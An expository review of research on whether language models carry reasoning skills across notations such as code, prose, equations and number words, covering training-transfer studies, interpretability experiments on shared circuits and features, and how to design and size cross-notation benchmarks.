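Developers have long mixed program code into pretraining, partly because they believe it improves reasoning in general, which would be transfer on a very large scale. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this belief by training models from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, with and without pure code. The model trained with code scored 14 percent lower on mathematics on average. It did about equally well on the easy problems of GSM8K, but scored 23 percent lower on the harder MATH benchmark and 47 percent lower on olympiad problems.

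Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one without code trained on more of everything else, including mathematics. The comparison shows that code helps with hard mathematics less than the text that replaced it, but it can't rule out that code helps somewhat.

A second comparison in the same study gives better evidence of transfer, this time from mathematics to code. Zhao and colleagues replaced the mathematics in the training data with other material, including more code. The model that kept its mathematics scored 37 percent higher on competitive programming problems from the website CodeForces, although it had seen less code. But it scored 17 percent lower on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what short programs do, so even this transfer did not extend to every programming task.

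Earlier studies found that training on code improved reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit came from pages that mix code with explanations, which those studies had counted as code. This is plausible, because such pages often state the same problem in two notations, which gives a model practice converting between them. But they kept the mixed pages in both models' training data, so their comparison doesn't test the suggestion directly.

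Training on code after pretraining has small and uneven effects. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How code helps different tasks?*, fine-tuned six models on 1,706 programming problems. All six improved at question answering, by 0.6 to 2.9 points on average, but only three improved at writing code. Llama 3.2 3B got worse at both code and mathematics but still answered more questions correctly. The gains in question answering are therefore unlikely to have come from greater programming skill. They may have come from something as simple as a change in how the models presented their answers.

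*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on code, on prose, on an equal mixture, and on neither. Code or the mixture came first on 64 percent of the natural-language tasks, only 14 points above the 50 percent expected by chance for two of four conditions. The figure was much higher, 86 percent, on mathematics and code understanding.

Waheed and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the programs in the training data. Pseudocode and flowcharts often helped as much as real code, while numbered steps in English generally helped least. If a model learned only the method from its examples, their notation should matter little, though the English steps may also have lost some detail in the rewriting. Replacing keywords and variable names did less harm than disrupting the layout, so the models seem to benefit more from the visible structure of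 code than from its vocabulary.

Other recent results are just as mixed. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on code often improves reasoning more than fine-tuning on prose, and that programs of intermediate complexity help most. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that a larger share of code in pretraining was associated with higher scores on some language benchmarks and lower scores on others, and that the pattern in small models was a poor predictor of the pattern in larger ones.

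### Training in several notations at once

A developer can teach a skill in several notations rather than rely on it carrying over from one. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, trained Gemma 2 9B to solve logic puzzles by reasoning in prose, in Python-like code that is never run, or in truth tables, which list the possible combinations of true and false and cross out those that break a rule. The puzzles were always written in prose. The table gives the model's accuracy on 203 puzzles when it had to reason in each notation.

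| Training | Code (%) | Prose (%) | Truth table (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 69.5 | 63.6 |
| Code only | 61.6 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| Prose only | 52.7 | 73.9 | 69.0 |
| Truth tables only | 53.2 | 69.0 | 71.9 |
| All three | 73.9 | 76.9 | 70.0 |

Training in one notation carried over poorly to the others. After learning to reason in code, the model solved 21 fewer puzzles when it reasoned in prose, and the only clear gain was in truth tables after training in prose. Training in all three notations raised the score in code to 73.9 percent, 12 points higher than training in code alone. The combined training used about three times as much data, but Zheng and colleagues report that it also beat an equal amount of varied training in a single notation. When the notations were combined, training in one seems to have helped with the others, which is hard to explain if the model learns a separate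 skill for each.

Mixing graphs and prose had the opposite effect in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Their problems came in both notations, whereas Zheng and colleagues' model always read prose and changed only how it reasoned. Combining ways of reasoning may be easier than combining notations the model has to read.

To test whether training carries over to another notation, researchers have to leave that notation out of the training, as Zheng and colleagues did with each of their three. After training in prose and truth tables, the model's score when it was told to use code rose from 56.7 to 65.5 percent, but it was ignoring that instruction. The same thing happened with truth tables after training in code and prose. In the remaining case, training in code and truth tables raised the score in prose from 69.5 to 71.4 percent, a gain of four puzzles.

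## Whether the same internal machinery serves every notation

Practice on graphs helped Lin and colleagues' small model with prose, so something inside the model must have served both notations, but training experiments can't show what it was. Researchers can look for it directly by reading and changing a model's internal values. They check whether the network uses the same parts for a sum written in digits, in a story and in Python. If a model has a separate skill for each notation, they should find separate parts. If it has one concept that some notations make harder to use, the different forms should converge on common parts after the initial processing.

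A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B), and updates that vector in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which respond to patterns in the vector and add to it. The vector for the last token of the prompt determines what the model writes next, so most studies focus on it.

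### Three ways to look inside a model

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some piece of information from these vectors. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, but with mixed notation they were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Guessing would get 50 percent. Yet a probe trained on 8,000 such questions could tell from a model's vector which number was larger in at least 93.5 percent of new ones.

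That doesn't mean the models represent size in the same way in both notations. A probe trained only on decimals did much worse on scientific notation, and the reverse was worse still, although a probe trained on both read both almost perfectly. With thousands of numbers to combine, a probe may find a combination that happens to work for both notations. (Yuchi and colleagues put the poor transfer down to the narrow data on which each probe had trained, which is also possible.)

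Representational similarity analysis measures how similarly a model represents different prompts. For example, an experimenter might write a prompt asking for an antonym and a prompt asking for a plural, each in English and in French. The experimenter records the vector that some part of the model produces for each of the four prompts and compares the vectors in pairs. That part groups prompts by concept if the two antonym vectors are the most similar, and by language if the two English vectors are. With hundreds of prompts, the experimenter correlates the measured similarities with an ideal pattern in which only prompts about the same concept match.

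Activation patching changes the model's internal activations instead of only reading them. Suppose a prompt gives the pairs hot → cold and big → small and asks what goes with "clean". A spoiled version gives house → cold and eagle → small, so its examples no longer pair opposites. The experimenter runs the model on the good prompt, saves the output of one attention head, and inserts it while the model processes the spoiled prompt. If "dirty" becomes much more likely, that head helps cause the answer. Testing every neuron this way would take too many runs, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once by assuming they are linear.

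Probes and similarity analysis can find information that the model never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the vectors for the objects, but replacing those vectors did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count. Patching can therefore show that a value affects the answer without showing what the value represents.

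### Arithmetic neurons

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as bare arithmetic, Python code and short word problems. The models had to answer immediately, in a single token. They answered many addition and subtraction problems correctly in every form, but their accuracy on multiplication differed widely between forms.

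| Model | Bare arithmetic (%) | Code (%) | Word problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |

Bare arithmetic was the hardest form for the smallest model, and word problems were the hardest for the other two. Going from 1 to 3 billion parameters tripled the score on bare multiplication but barely changed the score on word problems, so scores on different forms don't necessarily improve together.

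To find the neurons responsible, Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model had solved and ranked its neurons separately for each form. They used attribution patching to pick 2,000 candidates per layer, then tested those candidates with exact patching and kept the best 200. A neuron counted as shared if it ranked highly in all three forms. They did this for each of the four operations. In the 8B model, they searched only from layer 16 upwards.

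The shared neurons matter for arithmetic. When Naganna and colleagues kept only these neurons, a few hundred per layer, and replaced the activity of all the other neurons in the late layers with its average, addition and subtraction still worked almost normally. Disabling only the shared neurons quickly ruined the arithmetic. Keeping a random set of the same size did not preserve it, and disabling one did not quickly ruin it. Both tests left attention heads and earlier layers intact, so those parts could still have been doing different work for each notation.

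Naganna and colleagues tested problems that the 8B model solved in one form and failed in another. They copied the values of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the multiplications, while copying the values of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

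But the copied activations may only have carried over the answer. Suppose the model computes 12 × 7 correctly in Python but fails on the bare expression. If the late neurons in the Python run already represent 84, copying their activations into the other run will make it produce 84 too, whatever went wrong earlier.

Other results in the same study make this likely. From layer 19 onwards, a probe could read the answer from the 8B model's vector more than half the time, and Naganna and colleagues copied neurons from layer 16 to the last layer. They also labelled the neurons by what each responds to or promotes. For the shared addition neurons in the 8B model, 75 to 81 percent of the labels, depending on the form, describe the result of the sum, such as the range it falls in or a pattern in its digits. A minority describe the numbers being added.

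A control with mismatched numbers could show what the copied neurons carry. If neurons from a run on 9 × 6 made the model answer 54 to 12 × 7, they would be carrying an answer. If the model still answered 84, they would be carrying something more general, perhaps a signal to multiply. Naganna and colleagues include such a condition in their method, but their reported results compare the matching copies only with random neurons. Copying only layers 16 to 18, before the answer becomes easy to read, would also help.

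Cheng and colleagues copied a subtraction from one English story into another, where it operated on the second story's numbers. This is better evidence of shared computation, because what they copied can't have been a finished answer.

Naganna and colleagues also describe copies in only one direction, from code or word problems into bare arithmetic. A bare sum is easy to read, so these repairs don't show what goes wrong when the model fails a word problem. The study does show that all three forms lead to many of the same late neurons, even in a model whose scores on two of them differ by 52 points. A large gap between notations is therefore compatible with a shared output stage.

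### Sums in words

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues looked at failures more systematically in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026). They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 2,000 sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian number words, so that "44 + 22 =" became "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" in English. The models saw one worked example and had to answer immediately.

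For each form, de Varda and colleagues paired problems that used the same numbers but opposite operations, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They estimated which neurons made the model more likely to give its answer to the first problem than its answer to the second, and treated the top 1 percent of neurons as the circuit for that form. Two random sets of that size would share about 1 percent of their neurons. The last column of the table converts the average overlap scores into the percentage of neurons shared.

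| Form | Median accuracy (%) | Neurons in common with the digit circuit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4 | – |
| English words | 36.4 | 25 |
| Spanish words | 17.9 | 14 |
| Italian words | 6.8 | 13 |

The overlap is far above chance but far from complete, and it is greatest in English, the verbal form the models handle best. Models whose English and digit circuits overlapped more also did better in English. On individual sums, an answer in words was almost always wrong when the digit circuit contributed little to it, and more likely to be right, though not certain to be, when the circuit contributed a lot. De Varda and colleagues confirmed with exact patching that the circuit had more influence on the sums that models got right.

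This fits the view that the model can do arithmetic but that some notations fail to engage that ability. It doesn't prove that view, because the circuits consist of neurons at the last token before the answer, where shared output machinery could again explain the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, a much simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, explained about as much of the variation in correctness as the circuit did in English, and almost four times as much in Spanish. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that two forms can use the same neurons without using the same procedure.

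Arithmetic may also be an unusually favourable case. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits separately in different variants of the same task. On a task of working out which person in a sentence receives something, a circuit found on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another. For some pairs of variants, neither circuit worked on the other variant, but this did not happen with any arithmetic pair.

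### Ten directions for eighteen concepts

*Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) tested a wider range of concepts and notations. Its 18 concepts included modular arithmetic, modus ponens and confounding. Yuan and Su wrote three examples of each concept in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. They recorded how five models, from the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 8B, represented the 324 texts.

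Form organized the representations more strongly than concept did. Similarities between the models' representations of texts correlated at 0.43 to 0.53 with the pattern expected if only form mattered, and at 0.10 to 0.20 with the pattern expected if only concept mattered. These ranges exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the maximum possible correlation is lower when fewer pairs match. About one pair of texts in 6 shares a form, which gives a maximum of about 0.64, and about one in 19 shares a concept, which gives a maximum of about 0.39. Form reached 67 to 82 percent of its maximum, and concept reached 26 to 52 percent.

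Yuan and Su then looked for a small part of the representation that varies only with the concept. They averaged each concept's vectors over all six forms, which largely cancels out the differences between forms, and found the ten directions along which the 18 averages differed most. In those directions, the correlation with concept rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, close to the maximum, and the correlation with form fell to 0.12 or less.

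Much of that improvement follows from the method, since Yuan and Su chose the directions to separate these concepts. In a fairer test, they found the directions using nine concepts and applied them to the other nine. The correlation was 0.28 to 0.33 in the three models they list. The maximum correlation is higher with fewer concepts, about 0.53, so these results are 53 to 62 percent of the maximum. The directions carry over to new concepts, but much less well than the first result suggests.

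To see whether the model uses these directions, Yuan and Su patched only that part of the vector. If **B** holds the ten directions as rows, the new vector is

h_new = h_target + **B**ᵀ**B**(h_source − h_target)

where h_source comes from the same concept in another form. They then checked how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Replacing the whole vector preserved 44 to 56 percent of them, and replacing only the ten directions preserved 90 to 96 percent. Yuan and Su take this as evidence that the directions are causally sufficient for reasoning across forms.

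The control with random directions undermines that conclusion. Replacing ten random directions preserved about 99 percent of the top tokens, which is more than the concept directions did. A patch scores well on this measure if it changes nothing, and ten directions out of as many as 4,096 are a small part of the vector. (The scores for the concept directions also all lie above their own 95 percent confidence intervals. Perhaps the scores come from the best layer and the intervals from an average, but Yuan and Su don't explain it.)

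They answer that the model does use the concept directions, because removing them altogether changes its predictions. But removing five directions that track form changed the predictions more in every model, and at least 14 times as much in all but GPT-2 XL. A stronger test would insert the directions from a different concept and check whether the output changes to match that concept.

The study's other main finding is that the results differed between notations. When Yuan and Su replaced the whole vector, moving from English to mathematics preserved 65 to 73 percent of the top tokens, compared with 16 to 22 percent for English to Python. They suggest that this is because prose and mathematics describe an inference, whereas code carries it out. But that does not explain why moving from English to Chinese preserved only 27 to 50 percent, since Chinese prose is as descriptive as English prose.

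A simpler explanation is that the measure depends on what text can come next. A Chinese sentence usually continues in Chinese and a Python function in Python, so a vector from English prose will favor the wrong tokens in both. The texts also already contain their conclusions, so the model can predict the next token without drawing the inference. And the examples aren't equivalent across forms. The English example of modus ponens is about rain and wet ground, while the Python version defines a function called "modus_ponens" that returns q if p is true, so a probe could identify the concept from the function's name.

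### Heads that cause answers and heads that track concepts

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that when a prompt illustrates a task with examples, a few attention heads transmit a compact signal for that task. They averaged each head's output over many antonym prompts and added the averages together to make a "function vector". When they inserted this vector into the model GPT-J as it completed the phrase 'The word "x", means', the model gave an antonym 55 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent without the vector. The vector also worked with many different prompt layouts, so it looked like a representation of the concept itself.

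Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether these vectors are the same across formats. They presented each of seven relations, including antonyms, cause and effect, and plurals, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. In four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, they used patching to rank attention heads by how much they help cause the right answer, and similarity analysis to rank them by how consistently they represent a relation across formats.

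The heads that cause answers and the heads that track concepts had no overlap among the top five in any model, and shared at most four among the top 20. Adding up the outputs of the first group gives a function vector, and doing the same for the second gives what Opiełka and colleagues call a concept vector. For one relation, the function vectors from open questions and from multiple choice were almost unrelated. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation and more weakly by format.

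Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with a query about "salty". Without an added vector, the model leaned towards the French word. The table shows which tokens became more likely, and by how many percentage points, when the researchers inserted an antonym vector.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
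| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin the French words for "sugary" and "sweet", and the bracket begins a multiple-choice answer such as "(d)". The function vector therefore encoded both the format and the relation, while the concept vector encoded mostly the relation. In a Spanish version of the test, a concept vector from English prompts made Spanish antonyms more likely.

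Multiple choice changes the task as well as the notation, since the model has to compare options and give a letter. But the function vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer with the word, so answering with a letter doesn't fully explain the grouping.

Some heads represent antonyms alike in open questions and multiple choice, and in English and French, which should not happen if the model had only a separate skill for each notation. If the model applied one shared concept in every notation, those heads should be the ones that cause its answers, but they had little effect when Opiełka and colleagues patched them. Concept vectors also did almost nothing in a prompt without examples, and could only strengthen a relation that the prompt already illustrated.

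Some of the evidence is less clear-cut. Patching across formats identified some of the same function heads, and copying one head's output from multiple choice into an open question in English raised the probability of the right word by up to 23 points. These heads evidently serve several formats, even though their signals differ. Patching one head at a time can also miss heads that work as a group or that others can replace. Opiełka and colleagues leave open whether the concept heads detect a relation that the function heads then carry out, or are only a backup.

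### Features shared across languages and pictures

Developers can study the internals of larger models that outsiders can use only through text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They worked with features, which are patterns of activity that a second network extracts from the model. These patterns often have a recognizable meaning.

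"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 were important enough to appear in the simplified circuit for all three. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. They also changed "small" to "hot", and one output language to another, each time leaving the other parts of the task unchanged. Replacing "opposite" required setting the synonym features to six times their natural strength, so the result is better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they normally contribute. English also had a special role, because the shared features affected English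 words more directly than French or Chinese ones.

These experiments avoid the main weakness of the arithmetic copying. The features came from English, but the model answered in French or Chinese, so the copying can't have transferred a finished English word.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar case when they studied addition. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and promotes results ending in 5. It was active for 36 + 59, in a table of running costs, and in a list of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes that began at minute 6 had to end at minute 45. It also helped Claude predict the year in a citation from a journal's volume number. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that Claude uses the same feature to add in very different texts.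 All of them used ordinary digits, though, so these examples don't show that the feature would also work for "thirty-six plus fifty-nine".

Larger models seem to share more of their internal machinery between languages, according to Anthropic, and sharing also seems to increase with context. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared paragraphs with their translations and found more features in common in the last sentence than in the first. Unrelated sentences showed the opposite trend, so the increase probably reflects shared meaning. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found shared circuits even when no language dominated the mixture. Features for particular languages acted in the final layers.

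Some features span even more distant notations. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a feature that responds to eyes in prose in several languages, in faces made of keyboard characters, and in drawings in SVG, a code that describes shapes. A circle in the code activates the feature only after other shapes have suggested a face. The researchers also turned smiles into frowns in both kinds of picture by suppressing a feature that is normally active just before the word "smile". Features like this one, which promote an output, worked better for changing drawings than features that respond to the input. This resembles the division between function and concept heads, although here the features that promote an output do cross notations.

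### Information the model doesn't use

Yuchi and colleagues' probes identified the larger number more accurately than the models' own answers did. Much of this gap may have come from the models not grasping the task, rather than from being unable to report information they had encoded. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probes learned from 8,000 labelled questions and the models saw one example. Llama 2 just picked the number in whichever position had been correct in that example. After Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same questions, the models' average accuracy rose from 57 to 92 percent, not far below the probes' 96.

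Adding the probe's error to the training objective raised the average to 95 percent. Yuchi and colleagues infer from this that better internal representations improve the answers, but the added error term also gave the models a second training signal about which number was larger.

Other studies have looked only at questions that a model gets wrong. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when the model had just given a wrong value, a probe on the final layer found the right one 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for guessing. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which concerns questions about cause and effect, has a stricter standard for saying that a model encodes an answer. It requires that a probe find the right answer, that it find the opposite answer when the evidence reverses, and that control probes do no better than chance. Even then, it claims only that the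 model's internal state and its output disagree.

Meeting that standard still doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divided the features that a probe relied on into those that also affected the model's output and those that didn't. Disabling the first group changed the model's answers much more often than disabling the second.

Having a concept means being able to use it where it applies. If only an experimenter's probe uses a model's representation of a concept, that representation alone can't show that the model has the concept. Similarly, a botanist can read past rainfall from a tree's rings, though the tree makes no use of that record.

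The probe result still counts against the claim that the model has learned only the surface of each notation, provided that the same probe works in a notation it wasn't trained on. If the information is already in the model, a better prompt or a little training should be enough to bring it into the answers. Yuchi and colleagues' models did improve quickly, but the study didn't compare them with a model that lacked the information, which might have learned just as fast.

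## How to test a concept across notations

Most people who evaluate a language model can't look inside it, so they have to judge it by its answers. What the answers can prove depends on the claim. If a model does well on the bus problem and others like it, a researcher might claim that the model:

- solves these problems in this form
- solves them in any familiar form
- has the concept of speed

The weakest claim requires a correct answer key, a grader that recognizes right answers, and enough problems for a stable score. Even then, it covers only problems like the ones in the test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that students take the AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

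To claim that a model solves the problems in any familiar form, a researcher has to name the forms, test the same problems in each, and show that accuracy hardly differs. Joint accuracy, the share of problems the model solves in every form, is more useful for this than average accuracy, because a model can't raise it by doing well in only one form.

The claim that a model understands a concept requires evidence beyond its performance on well-practised forms. The model should be able to translate a problem from one form into another, work in a notation it has to learn from the prompt, and recognize that a problem is about speed when the text doesn't say so. People will still disagree about how much of this is enough, but a researcher can at least say before the test which results would count against the claim.

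Researchers often make a stronger claim than their test supports. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) describes how creators of early benchmarks presented them as datasets for measuring accuracy on a task, while later papers call benchmarks measures of "general intelligence". One of these later papers describes three older benchmarks this way, although their creators never made that claim.

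### Whether two forms measure the same thing

Construct validity is how well a test score reflects what the test is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4 percent came with any evidence of it. Their main example, GSM8K, has a single score, although its creators say its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and its problems also require arithmetic. Bean and colleagues recommend testing reading comprehension and logical reasoning separately, and letting models answer with an expression that the grader evaluates, so that arithmetic errors don't affect the score.

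Tests of one ability should agree with each other, and they should agree less with tests of other abilities. Psychologists call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies them to benchmarks. To apply them to notation, a researcher could test two concepts, such as speed and percentages, as both stories and equations. A model that does poorly on speed stories should also do poorly on speed equations if it has a single concept of speed, or on percentage stories if its competence is tied to notation. Comparing total scores across many models won't distinguish these possibilities, because strong models tend to do better at everything.

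Psychologists also have a more exact requirement, called measurement invariance. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, which concerns an intelligence test, explains that scores should differ only if people differ in the attribute that the test measures. Sühr and colleagues give the formal version:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the ability, g is the test-taker's group, and F is the distribution of scores. Among test-takers with the same ability y, the distribution of scores should not depend on the group. The groups usually consist of people, but g can also be the format of the test. *The Influence of Web- Versus Paper-based Formats* examines whether a questionnaire about tobacco dependence is invariant between a web page and paper. For the bus problem, g would be the notation.

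Invariance comes in stages, which *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* sets out for surveys. They are easiest to see in a simple model of the score on item i:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

The slope λ_i measures how strongly the score depends on the ability, α_i is a fixed starting level, and ε_i is noise. Configural invariance requires that the same items reflect the same ability in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal slopes, and scalar invariance adds equal starting levels. If stories and equations have equal slopes but the starting level for stories is ten points lower, researchers can use either form to study how models differ, but they can't conclude that a model with 70 percent on stories is worse than another with 75 percent on equations.

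Sühr and colleagues write that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. A flawed test would fit the view that the notation keeps a model from showing what it understands, while a different construct would fit the view that competence is tied to notation. An invariance test can reveal a problem but can't distinguish between these explanations.

The closest existing study compares languages rather than notations. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the same 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They used the Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the model's ability θ minus the problem's difficulty b:

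P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

They used the quarter of the problems with the most stable difficulty rankings to correct for each language's overall difficulty, then checked each remaining problem for a further shift in difficulty. On average, 48.3 percent of the problems became significantly easier or harder relative to English, compared with 31.8 percent on a general-knowledge benchmark. Across both benchmarks, a significant shift changed a model's chance of solving a problem by roughly 38 percentage points.

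These percentages may be somewhat high. Many of the models probably share a few ancestors and inherit their weaknesses, which would make the estimates look more precise than they are. All of the models have fewer than 20 billion parameters. But if changes of notation work similarly, an average gap will hide large changes on particular problems. The problems with the largest changes are also the ones to check first for mistakes in the rewriting.

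### Building the test

A researcher should write one formal specification of each problem and generate every form from it. For the bus trip, the specification would define x as the one-way distance in miles and include the speeds of 20 and 3 miles an hour, the equation x/20 + x/3 = 6, and the answer, 360/23. Atta-Duncan generated 3,600 problems with exact fractions this way. A language model can also write the forms from the specification. In *When Specifications Conflict* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro turned executable rules into prose, formal notation and a mixture of the two, and the researchers spot-checked the results.

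A specification fixes the answer, but the English version may not express the same problem. Liu and colleagues derived their puzzles from formal rules and then put them into English, where a phrase like "it is not the case that" can leave a reader unsure how much of the sentence it negates. Experts therefore have to check that the quantity to be found is the same in every form. People who see two versions side by side may use one to interpret the other and miss a difference, as the annotators of Borah and colleagues' disguised puzzles apparently did. A better check is to give each expert only one form and have them say what quantity they need to find, then solve for it. If one expert answers 360/23 and another answers 720/23, the question "how far did he go" needs rewriting.

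The forms should also take about the same amount of calculation. Reading a story will always take different work from reading an equation, and the test is about that difference, but the vector version of a geometry problem doesn't have to take 15 more operations. The researcher can count the operations in a standard solution for each form and drop badly matched problems. If that would leave too few problems, models can submit an expression, as Bean and colleagues suggest for GSM8K, or solve the bare calculation separately as a baseline.

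*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires different prompts for the same task to keep the answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method constant. The level of reasoning is the hardest to hold constant. The same token limit doesn't allow quite the same amount of work in every notation, because an unfamiliar one can use up many tokens. It's safer to test each notation at several limits, including one high enough that answers are rarely cut off, and to record how many tokens the model used. This will show whether a gap between notations closes only when the model writes more.

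Researchers should record wrong answers separately from other failures. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), which tests how well models write formal specifications, records timeouts, unsupported formats and grading software failures separately instead of scoring them as zero. Nath and colleagues also separated formatting violations and program crashes from mathematical errors. Without such records, a safety filter's refusals can look like a failure to read scrambled text. Researchers should also check the grader. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for finding the final answer in a model's text, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

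Leaving out every refused or unfinished answer can also mislead, since models may fail to finish the hardest problems most often. A researcher can report two scores, one that counts missing answers as wrong and one that leaves them out. If the gap between notations is large in one score and absent in the other, the test hasn't shown whether the model can solve the problems.

Finally, the model should translate problems without solving them. It's better to ask for a short Python function that takes any two speeds and any total time and returns the distance than to ask for an equation, because a model could work out the answer some other way and write x = 360/23. The grader can run the function on new values, so a function that only returns 360/23 will fail. The test should also go from equation to story, although people will have to grade the stories.

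If the model then solves its own translation, it has used two passes. For a fair comparison, the researcher should also have the model restate the problem in its original notation before solving it. Jawandhia and colleagues didn't include this control, which is partly why their large gains from converting vector problems are hard to interpret.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model answers 500 problems as stories and again as equations, and 18 percent of the answers flip between right and wrong. The researcher also gives it the same stories a second time and finds flips on 6 percent. When a writer retells the stories in completely different words, 12 percent flip. (All of these numbers are invented.)

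Rewording alone would produce 12 of the 18 points, so the change of notation seems to account for about 6. Subtracting the 6 percent from reruns as well would count chance twice, because the 12 percent already includes run-to-run variation in the model's answers to retold stories. Roughly a third of the flips come from chance, a third from wording and a third from notation.

The subtraction is only approximate because a change of notation can undo a flip that rewording would have caused. If the two causes were independent, notation would have to change the result on about 8 percent of the problems to raise the flip rate from 12 to 18 percent. The 6-point difference is also subject to sampling error, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points if the two kinds of flip fall on unrelated problems.

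The 6 percent might be different for equations, so the researcher should rerun those too. An equation can be paraphrased by changing the letter and the order, as in (1/3 + 1/20)y = 6, which is still the bus equation. If equations are much noisier than stories, a baseline from stories alone will overstate the effect of notation.

*Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in scores into that due to the difficulty of the problems, sensitivity to the prompt, and differences between runs. Separating the last two requires several runs of each version, but the study used only one.

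### How many problems the test needs

Changing the notation can turn wrong answers right as well as right answers wrong. If 11 percent of answers go from right to wrong and 7 percent go from wrong to right, 18 percent have flipped but accuracy is only 4 points lower. To find out whether a gap like this could be due to chance, a researcher needs to compare the results in the two notations problem by problem.

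Give each problem a score of +1 if the model solves only the story, −1 if it solves only the equation, and 0 if it solves both or neither. The average of these scores is the notation gap g. Their variance is about d, the share of problems that flip, so with n problems the standard error of the gap is about √(d/n). The usual aim is a test that finds a real gap of size g 80 percent of the time and reports a gap that doesn't exist 5 percent of the time. For that, g has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

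n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g²

If 15 percent of the problems flip, 10 percent in one direction and 5 percent in the other, the gap is 5 points, and detecting it takes 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470 problems. Using the exact variance, d − g² = 0.15 − 0.05², lowers that number by about eight.

Many published tests are smaller. With the same share of flips, Nath and colleagues' 85 problems could reliably detect a gap of about 12 points, and Jawandhia and colleagues' 158 could detect one of about 9. These tests can still detect smaller gaps, but, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) notes about the same formula, they will miss them more often.

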